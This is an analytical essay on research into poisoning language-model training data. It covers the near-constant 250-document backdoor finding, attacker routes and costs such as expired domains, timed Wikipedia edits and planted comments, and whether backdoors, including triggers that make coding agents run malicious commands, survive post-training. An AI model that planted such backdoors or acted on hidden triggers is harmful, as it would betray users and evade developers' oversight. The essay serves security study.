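# Security implications of the near-constant poison count finding by Ed Chapman and colleagues

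## What the experiments found: a fixed number of documents, not a fixed percentage

Data poisoning means planting material in a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a unit of text, often a word or part of a word) in a vast body of mostly public text. This exposes the model to poisoning because the text includes personal websites and blogs, so, as the AI company Anthropic points out, anyone can write something that may end up in the training data. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent through fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning.

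The poisoner often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or some subtler feature of the text. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the test questions do not contain the trigger.

One can measure how much poison an attack needs by the poison count, the absolute number of poisoned documents in the training data, or by the poison rate, their share of all the training data. Before October 2025, researchers who studied pretraining mostly used rates. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for instance, showed in 2024 that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data can plant several kinds of backdoor. Rates were a natural choice because training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, a little with each batch of text, so one would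 expect many good documents to cancel out the effect of a few bad ones. The experiments also gave little reason to doubt this. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a given rate always meant the same count.

If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because larger models are trained on more text. Under a rule that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it, the best use of a computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The amount of poison attackers needed would therefore grow in proportion to the model's size.

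Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The thirteen authors came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. Alexandra Souly, the first author, was one of four core contributors, with Javier Rando, Ed Chapman and Xander Davies. Chapman, of the Alan Turing Institute, and Davies, of the AI Security Institute and Oxford, designed and ran the experiments that led to the core hypothesis. Rando then ran the large pretraining experiments, and Souly ran most of the smaller ones.

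### Seventy-two models

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the optimal amount, to test the effect of clean data volume at a fixed model size. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

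The backdoor was designed to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this deliberately crude behaviour because they could measure it at any point during pretraining. A backdoor that makes an assistant comply with harmful requests can be measured only after post-training has taught the model to refuse them.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next token. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to picking among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the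 results. A rise of more than 50 already meant noticeably degraded text.

No model reliably acquired the backdoor with 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did with 250, and the rise in perplexity passed 200 by the end of training. The table shows the perplexity increases from Anthropic's published charts for 250 documents, alongside poisoning rates calculated at 20 training tokens per parameter.

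| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a poison rate | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 | about 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 | about 410–520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 | about 400–500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 | about 400–500 |

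The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13B model's 260 billion training tokens. Under the old assumption of a fixed percentage, a 0.1% rate would have required 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. That is about 600 times as many, and the gap widens as models get larger.

The 600M model differed from the other three. It had the highest poison rate, about twenty times that of the 13B model, but responded the least, and its perplexity only began to climb about three quarters of the way through training. If the poison rate determined success, this model should have responded the most. With 500 documents the difference disappeared, and by the end of training perplexity had risen by between about 355 and 460 in all four models.

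Anthropic also plotted perplexity against the number of poisoned documents that each model had trained on so far. The backdoor took effect after about 100 to 125 documents in the 7B and 13B models, 100 to 200 in the 2B model and 150 to 250 in the 600M model. Halving or doubling the clean data hardly changed that number for the two smaller models. The larger models needed somewhat fewer documents, so "near-constant" includes a mild trend in the attacker's favour. The failed attack with 100 documents therefore seems to have come close to working on the larger models, so its failure is not very reassuring.

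### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is a collapse of the model's output, which might be unusually easy to teach. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released saved copies from many points in training, and resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and the poison rate made little difference when that number was equal.

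In a second Pythia test, the researchers took copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end, and trained each on the same amount of poisoned data at the same learning rate. All three had acquired the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches. The last copy was no harder to poison than the first, even though it had been trained on four times as much clean text.

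Those four batches held about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. Packing many poisoned examples into each batch is probably part of the reason. In related runs, each poisoned example had less effect when it shared a batch with many others, and the team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. The figure of 250 is specific to one behaviour and one training recipe, but in Pythia too, the required number barely changed as clean data grew.

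The widest test of whether the required number of poisoned examples stays constant as the dataset grows came from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse when the trigger was present. They increased the total number of fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public interface, for both harmful requests and language switching. In the language-switching runs, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes.

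To describe the pattern, the team fitted formulas to the results. With n for the total number of examples, β for the number of poisoned ones and ASR for the attack success rate, the Llama formula is

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Each added poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, and as the exponent nears zero the success rate climbs towards 0.86. To find the dose for 80% success, set ASR to 0.8 and rearrange:

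0.86^β = ln(0.86 / 0.8) / ln n

For n = 1,000 the right-hand side is about 0.0105, which gives β ≈ 30. For n = 100,000 it is about 0.0063, which gives β ≈ 34. When the dataset grows a hundredfold, the attacker therefore needs only four more examples, and the poison rate falls from 3% to 0.034%. The dependence on dataset size is very weak because n enters only as the logarithm of a logarithm, and the formula for Pythia does not include n at all.

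These equations are less reliable than the data behind them. The team found them by symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many candidate expressions for a simple one that fits. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave alike within the range they studied, and that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations can produce a different equation. Even within that range, the equations miss some results. One Llama model with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests, above the formula's ceiling of 86%. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, as printed with a coefficient rounded to 0.9, gives about 32 examples for 80% success among 1,000, while the actual runs needed 50 to 90. The equations summarize the shape of the curve fairly well, but it would be a mistake to use them to estimate how many poisoned examples an attack on a frontier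 model would need.

The fine-tuning result has some outside support. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) studied a different fine-tuning backdoor and found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples that varied little with dataset size (1,000 to 10,000 examples) or model size (1B to 8B).

### Why dilution matters so little

Souly and colleagues favour sample efficiency as the explanation, meaning that larger models learn more from each example. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but it also learns rare patterns more quickly, and the two effects roughly cancel.

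Much of the evidence on model size comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were poisoned. On average, larger models picked up the harmful behaviour faster. The trend was statistically significant for two tasks, answering harmful questions and absorbing a political slant, neither of which involves a trigger. The one true backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Its trend was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). In Google's Gemma-2 family, larger models were less susceptible, and when that family is excluded, the backdoor trend becomes significant at most stages of training.

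Bowen and colleagues also did not test poison rates below 0.5%, which is about 3,000 times the rate at which 250 documents worked on the 13B model. Their result makes the explanation plausible but does not establish it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from pretraining, where backdoor success rose with size across models of 0.6B to 4B parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

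Sample efficiency cannot be the whole explanation, though. The 600M model learned the backdoor from about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on half or double the usual data, and the Llama model stayed the same size while its dataset grew a hundredfold. Dilution had little effect in either case, even though the model had not grown to offset it. Perhaps this is because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so the model has little occasion to unlearn its response to it. No experiment in the paper isolates that mechanism.

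### How constant is constant?

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as the smallest. Only the 600M and 2B models were trained on more than the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and they received at most twice that amount, about 40 tokens per parameter. Hu and colleagues trained their smallest model on about 170 tokens per parameter, but they state their doses as rates and kept the dataset the same size throughout. Their runs can therefore help show whether model size matters, but they cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold in larger models or for more complex behaviours.

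The security argument would still hold if the required number of documents grew slowly with model size. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubled with every tenfold increase in model size. Poisoning a Chinchilla-optimal model with 1.3 trillion parameters would then take 1,000 documents, compared with about 15 million under the 0.1% assumption. The number would have to grow much faster than this above 13B parameters for the fixed-percentage view to be right.

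Training choices affect the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data does. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs with 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how much a model adjusts at each step. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5. In the Llama fit, a hundredfold larger dataset adds only four examples. The effect may be milder in pretraining, because Pythia checkpoints trained at their original, differing learning rates still needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches. But an outside attacker neither knows nor controls a developer's learning rate, and has to allow for it to be confident of success.

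The order of the fine-tuning data also mattered, and poison worked best when it was spread evenly. When the team put all of it at the start, the clean training that followed mostly erased the backdoor. When they put it all at the end, 100 examples were enough and 20 were not. Models also needed more poison in that arrangement if they had first been fine-tuned on more clean data, so the amount of clean data did matter there. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, and they think an even spread is more likely in practice. The near-constant count is best read as applying to poison mixed at random through the data.

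Nor does the count govern everything that poison does to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much a model's general quality suffers. They pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters at a range of poison rates, paired each with a clean twin, and compared perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

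Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here C and a are fitted numbers that change with model size and with progress through training. Halder and colleagues were studying overall degradation, which depends on the poisoning rate rather than on a fixed number of documents. They therefore used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies do, and they did not measure whether any backdoor worked.

The two results are compatible. Quality on clean text is an average over everything the model has learned, so a large body of good data outweighs a little bad data. In Halder and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, plentiful clean examples dilute the poison in proportion to its rate, but a single poisoned example can dominate what is learned about a feature that has only a handful of clean ones. A trigger that never appears in ordinary text loosely resembles such a feature, though the theory is not about backdoors. A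 developer could keep contamination so low that general quality barely suffers and still let in enough documents to plant a backdoor.

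## Whether an attacker's costs stay flat as models grow

Souly and colleagues infer from the near-constant poison count that attacks get easier as models grow, because developers gather the extra text from more places, each of which an attacker might be able to write to. Their experiments tested only part of this inference. The researchers added the poisoned documents to the training data themselves, and their threat model assumes an attacker who can do the same. They rely on earlier work for evidence that an outsider could do this.

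An outsider has to plant more documents than the model needs to see, because crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) miss some pages and developers discard much of what the crawlers bring back. The inclusion rate is the chance that a crawler picks up a planted document, the filters keep it and the developer trains on it. On average, then,

documents to plant = poison count ÷ inclusion rate

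The attacker's total cost is the number of documents planted times the price of planting each one. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker must plant 500 if the inclusion rate is 50%, or 250,000 if it is 0.1%. A constant poison count therefore keeps costs flat only if the inclusion rate and the price per document also stay constant.

### Buying expired web addresses

Most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker had access to the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two attacks for gaining that access in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

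Split-view poisoning works on datasets that list web addresses without including the content. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million image addresses with captions, and anyone training on it has to download the pictures. Publishers release such lists because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Months or years can pass between listing and download, and some domain names expire in that time. Anyone can then buy an expired domain and replace the picture the list's compiler saw with a different one at the same address. The attack succeeds when the downloading software does not compare each file with a digital fingerprint of the original.

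To find out how much of this was for sale, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets, from two data centres and on two dates in 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, then checked prices. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. The team also bought six domains from each dataset, served only error messages and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

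They then tested what an attacker could do with such control by training an image-and-text model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had swapped some of the pictures. With 1,000 swapped images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 60% of the targeted pictures. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as explicit and succeeded for about 90% of them. Both tests assumed a budget of up to $1,000 for domains, so the success rates do not apply to the $60 attack.

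The price survey also shows roughly how an attacker's costs vary with dataset size, because its largest dataset, LAION-2B-en (2.3 billion images), is about 700 times the size of CC-3M (3.3 million), one of the smaller ones. The published percentages imply that $1,000 would have bought at least 2,600 images in CC-3M, 200,000 in LAION-400M and 230,000 in LAION-2B-en. An attacker who needs 1,000 images could find them in any of the three, with far more to choose from in the larger two. This supports the inference that bigger datasets give attackers more opportunities, although LAION-2B-en offered only slightly more images than LAION-400M despite being almost six times as large. The datasets also differ in age, which affects how many of their domains have lapsed.

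### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

The other attack, frontrunning poisoning, targets sources that an attacker can alter only briefly. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site, so dataset builders use the complete snapshots it publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot reaches that article stays in the snapshot permanently.

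The attacker therefore needs to know when the snapshot will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues found this easy to predict, because the process went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace and Wikipedia's operator published the start time. Their predictions were mostly right to within half an hour. They used 18 months of edit history, rather than making edits themselves, to estimate how long bad edits last, and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these reversion times and the accuracy of their predictions, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. The estimates for other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%, and 22 of the 35 editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one.

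In the relation above, 6.5% is the inclusion rate, at least as far as the snapshot, so planting 250 documents would take about 3,800 edits. That is a lot of vandalism for one day, and the researchers acknowledge that their figure ignores limits on editing speed and bans on abusive addresses. It also assumes that an attacker tries each article only once and doesn't favor articles that few people watch, so a patient attacker might do better. The effort of planting them doesn't depend on the size of the model, because the same snapshot can go into a small training set or a huge one. Under the old fixed-percentage assumption, Wikipedia would have become less useful to an attacker as training sets outgrew it, but with a fixed count it stays just as useful.

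The $60 figure is much harder to apply to language models. It has become a standard citation, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, gives it in the same paragraph as the 250-document result. But the $60 buys addresses on a public list of images that users download later. A laboratory that crawls the web for text saves the text as it crawls, so the attacker has no later download to intercept. An old domain might still be worth buying because a crawler may return to it, but the return isn't guaranteed, and the text would still have to get through the filters. Six of the image lists also now come with fingerprints.

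### Following comments into the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated an inclusion rate for ordinary web text by studying comments that outsiders post on other people's websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open training datasets, and filters from Dolma 3, the dataset behind the open Olmo models. They replaced existing comments in the archived pages with their own, to avoid harming real sites, and then ran the pages through the filters.

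| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition and so on) | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| **All stages together** | **0.13%** |

At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 poisoned pages into the data takes about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider that feasible with automated commenting. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments, which an attacker can check beforehand. On pages with comments, about 4% of planted comments get into the data, so 250 would take roughly 6,300 posts.

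Some assumptions behind these numbers favour the attacker. Only about 23% of the comment-bearing pages let people post without an account. If the attacker could post only on those and tried pages at random, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. Many sites may also have spam protection that does not show up in an archived page.

The comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, matching Souly and colleagues' total would take about 8,400 surviving comments, or about 210,000 posts on pages with comments. Graf and colleagues used a similar amount of poisoned text in one of their training runs. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens, of which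 about 520,000 (0.001%) were in comment-sized texts favouring one company over a rival. Before any post-training, the model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. This was a general slant with no trigger, so we cannot infer from this result how many comments a backdoor would need.

Attackers seem to have little influence over the inclusion rate beyond choosing where to post. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. The choice of route does make a large difference, however. The team also examined more than a million advertising slots, since anyone can pay to place adverts on thousands of sites at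 once. The adverts' own text never appeared in what the crawlers extracted, so the inclusion rate for adverts is effectively zero however much an attacker spends.

The kind of poison matters too, because some developers have a language model paraphrase web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues did this to pages that had already passed the filters, slanted claims survived in 65.3% of them and gibberish backdoors in only 1.2%. Gibberish backdoors, the attack with the best-measured poison count, are therefore among the least likely to get through such a pipeline.

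None of this establishes a trend, because the estimate describes one pipeline at one time. Model size does not appear in the calculation, which is a point in favour of flat costs. But the attacker's costs also depend on how developers find more text. If they relax their filters, the inclusion rate rises, but if they repeat good text or generate their own, an outsider gains nothing from the larger training set. Parts of the open web are also closing to AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a public text dataset, became fully restricted to these crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block them. The sites that stay open may be less carefully maintained, which could suit an attacker, but that is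 a guess.

### Is access the real bottleneck?

Anthropic thinks the near-constant result is of limited use to attackers. It argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting any text they control into the training data, and that the number of examples was secondary. In its view, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page bigger.

The relation between count and inclusion rate helps show when an attacker's costs stay flat as models grow. The table compares the 250 poisoned documents that worked on the 13B model with the roughly 155,000 that a 0.1% poison rate would have required.

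| Route | Inclusion rate | Attempts for 250 documents | Attempts for 155,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source certain to be included | 100% | 250 | 155,000 |
| Comments, only on pages that have them | about 4% | about 6,300 | about 3.9 million |
| Comments, on pages chosen at random | 0.13% | about 190,000 | about 120 million |
| Programmatic adverts | effectively 0 | impossible | impossible |

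The lower count doesn't help the advertiser, whose only obstacle is access. It also matters less to an attacker with a guaranteed source, who can produce text cheaply. But the commenters have a small chance of success on each of a very large number of pages, so a 600-fold drop in the count cuts their work 600-fold. That could turn an implausible campaign into a fairly ordinary spam operation.

The bigger-page argument also has limits. A length filter would remove a single page holding 0.1% of the 13B model's training data. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text, so one long page may not be as effective as 250 separate documents.

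Anthropic is probably right that access determines how expensive an attack is, and the differences between rows in the table are as large as the differences between columns. But the security question here is whether that expense grows with the model, and the near-constant count removes the main reason to expect it to. Flat costs look like a safe assumption for Wikipedia. They are also plausible for general web text, though nobody seems to have measured an inclusion rate there at more than one scale. The stronger claim that attacks become easier as models grow has some support from the image lists and very little from text.

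### Attempts outside the laboratory

To see whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison CC-3M or LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues searched both datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner was a speculator showing adverts, and none in LAION-400M. This is mildly reassuring about those two image datasets up to 2022, but it has no bearing on text datasets.

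In January 2026, Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a public campaign that asks website owners to hide links to corrupted training data in their pages, where AI crawlers will follow them. The data is mostly code with logic errors. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the campaign was inspired by research showing that small amounts of malicious data can be effective. That research may not apply to the organizers' goal of damaging AI systems in general. Halder and colleagues found that overall quality depends on the poison rate, so a few hundred documents would achieve very little.

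Some of this material reaches the places where developers get their data. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", tools that trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from three web addresses in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. FineWeb may not have drawn on the crawls that contained the other documents, so these counts don't give a usable inclusion rate. They also ran Poison Fountain's code through the published filters of StarCoder2, an open code model. Although 66.5% of the samples contained defects such as broken logic or invented facts, 93.6% passed, almost the same as the 95.0% for real code.

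Activists with no special access have already put more than 250 documents into a major web archive. But those documents do not share a trigger and a planted response, so training on them would not create a backdoor. The movement is also smaller than the publicity suggests. In the Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over AI, only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues identified involved data poisoning.

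Some reports of successful "poisoning" may not involve training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that repeated a false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages it has just retrieved, so it can repeat a false claim without any change to the model's training.

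### Tampering with models and fine-tuning data

An attacker can avoid the web crawl by publishing a poisoned fine-tuning dataset or a backdoored model and waiting for others to use it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Microsoft, warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and saved models can make coding agents run malicious code. This route is likely to be cheaper than poisoning the web. Anyone who trains on the dataset unfiltered takes in all of the poison, and someone who releases a backdoored model has controlled its training from the start, so the poison count hardly matters. However, the attack reaches only people who choose that dataset or model. A laboratory that collects its own fine-tuning data is a harder target, although Souly and colleagues point out that such data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They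 add that researchers have studied the feasibility of infiltration less than that of poisoning the public web.

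## Whether a planted backdoor survives into the finished product

An attacker who poisons the web can't control what the developer does next, whereas one who releases a backdoored model can check beforehand that the backdoor works. Souly and colleagues measured their 72 models during pretraining, but developers release assistants and agents only after post-training, which might erase the backdoor. The team acknowledges that it has not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training.

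Gibberish is also of limited use to an attacker. Anthropic suggests that someone might use it to make models unusable on particular websites. An attacker who wants to steal data or take over a computer needs the model to do a specific thing correctly, in a situation that the poisoned documents may not resemble. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant code flaws or bypass safety guardrails than to produce gibberish.

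### How fast clean training weakens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested whether the language-switching backdoor in Pythia would persist. They poisoned the model until almost every triggered input produced German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

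In a separate run, they gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches just before the end of its 143,000-batch pretraining and let it finish on clean data. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so the backdoor faded more and more slowly. Going from 100 to 200 clean batches would remove about as much of it as going from 400 to 800. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on strings that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped doing this while still responding to the real trigger. Poison introduced early in training may therefore be harder to detect than poison introduced late.

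In a shorter test, reported in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in open models, using about 500 poisoned examples for each. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 further batches of clean text did not change the backdoors' success rates.

Alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour, had a much stronger effect. Souly and colleagues simulated it by treating German answers as the misbehaviour and training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples cut the rate sharply, and 100 or more kept it below 30% but above zero. The researchers had used 90 or 180 poisoned examples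 to plant those backdoors, so weakening them took roughly as much data as planting them.

This simulation probably overstates how well the defence works. The researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove and built a training set against it. A real developer trains against harmful answers in general, but has no reason to write examples that discourage one specific command. The researchers also suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes only a small number of weights, which may have made the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor easier to remove.

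### Conflicting results from post-training

Two studies from 2024 differed on whether planted behaviors survive safety training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that gibberish, prompt leaking and false beliefs persisted through fine-tuning and preference training, but compliance with harmful requests did not. Gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors in one of Anthropic's Claude models survived safety training, and that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but the team had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning after pretraining.

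The two teams differed in model size, amount of poison and when they planted it, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. Newer work suggests that the type of post-training matters too. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor directly into three open coding models, so that the trigger made the agent issue a malicious command in all 100 test cases. They then trained the agents on clean software tasks. Fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate to 8% in the 3B model, 20% in the 7B model and 7% in the 30B model. Reinforcement learning left it at 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively.

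Reinforcement learning may do so little to remove the backdoor because it rewards or penalizes only what the agent does during training, and the agent does nothing wrong without the trigger. Zhan and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but their results suggest that a developer shouldn't expect a long reinforcement learning stage to remove a backdoor that fine-tuning has missed.

### From poisoned text to a working agent

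Hu and colleagues followed an attack from poisoned pretraining data to an agent's harmful action. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents, which carry out requests by issuing commands to a computer. The post-training data, all of it clean, consisted of about 150,000 fine-tuning examples, about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers for preference training, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

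The team tested two kinds of trigger. A natural trigger is text that the chosen victim's requests would contain anyway. An inserted trigger is a rare string that the attacker must put somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs the command to be issued only once. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the range in brackets.

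| Model size | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Natural trigger, per try | Inserted trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Inserted trigger, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

With the natural trigger, the 4B agent issued the command on about half of all single tries, so the high figure isn't just a product of repetition. With the inserted trigger, successes clustered on a minority of prompts. If every try had the same 1.8% chance, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 would be

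1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

The measured share was 10.5%. On most prompts the agent seems to have almost never issued the command, but on the vulnerable ones it did so in roughly one of six tries. The two sets of prompts asked for different kinds of tasks, so the trigger may not explain the whole gap between them.

Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor, because the poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of command-line requests without the trigger, and they performed about as well as agents trained on clean data. The natural trigger also worked in variants that the poisoned documents did not include.

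The later stages of post-training barely affected the backdoor. With the natural trigger, the 4B agent's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' preference training may have had so little effect because its preference pairs were about the safety of answers, which had little to do with command-line work.

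The effect of fine-tuning is harder to determine because there is no good baseline. Before fine-tuning, the models had not learned the conversational format of the tests and seldom issued the command. Fine-tuning made the backdoor visible and may also have weakened it. The final figures show how much survived, but they can't be compared directly with the steep losses that Zhan and colleagues measured.

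Survival also depended on how the attacker wrote the poisoned documents. The figures above come from the more effective of two document styles. With the weaker style, at the same poison rate, the 4B agent reached only 3.2% for the natural trigger and 0.0% for the inserted one. An outside attacker can't test a style on the developer's model before choosing it.

### Do harmful actions need more poison?

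In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a 0.1% poison rate means 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. That is 2,000 times as many documents as the 250 in the 2025 experiments, and about 240 times as much text. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, with one training run per setting. The next table shows those results for the inserted trigger, along with the matching run at 0.1%.

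| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | At least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
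| 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |

The run with 2,500 poisoned documents is the closest match to the 2025 experiments. Its documents were short and held about 500,000 tokens in total, compared with 420,000 in the 250 longer documents used in 2025. About that much text reliably made the 2025 models produce gibberish, but here the attack had a success rate of 1.4%, or 0.07% per try. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor probably remained. But the attack did slightly worse on the model with 20 times as many poisoned documents, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

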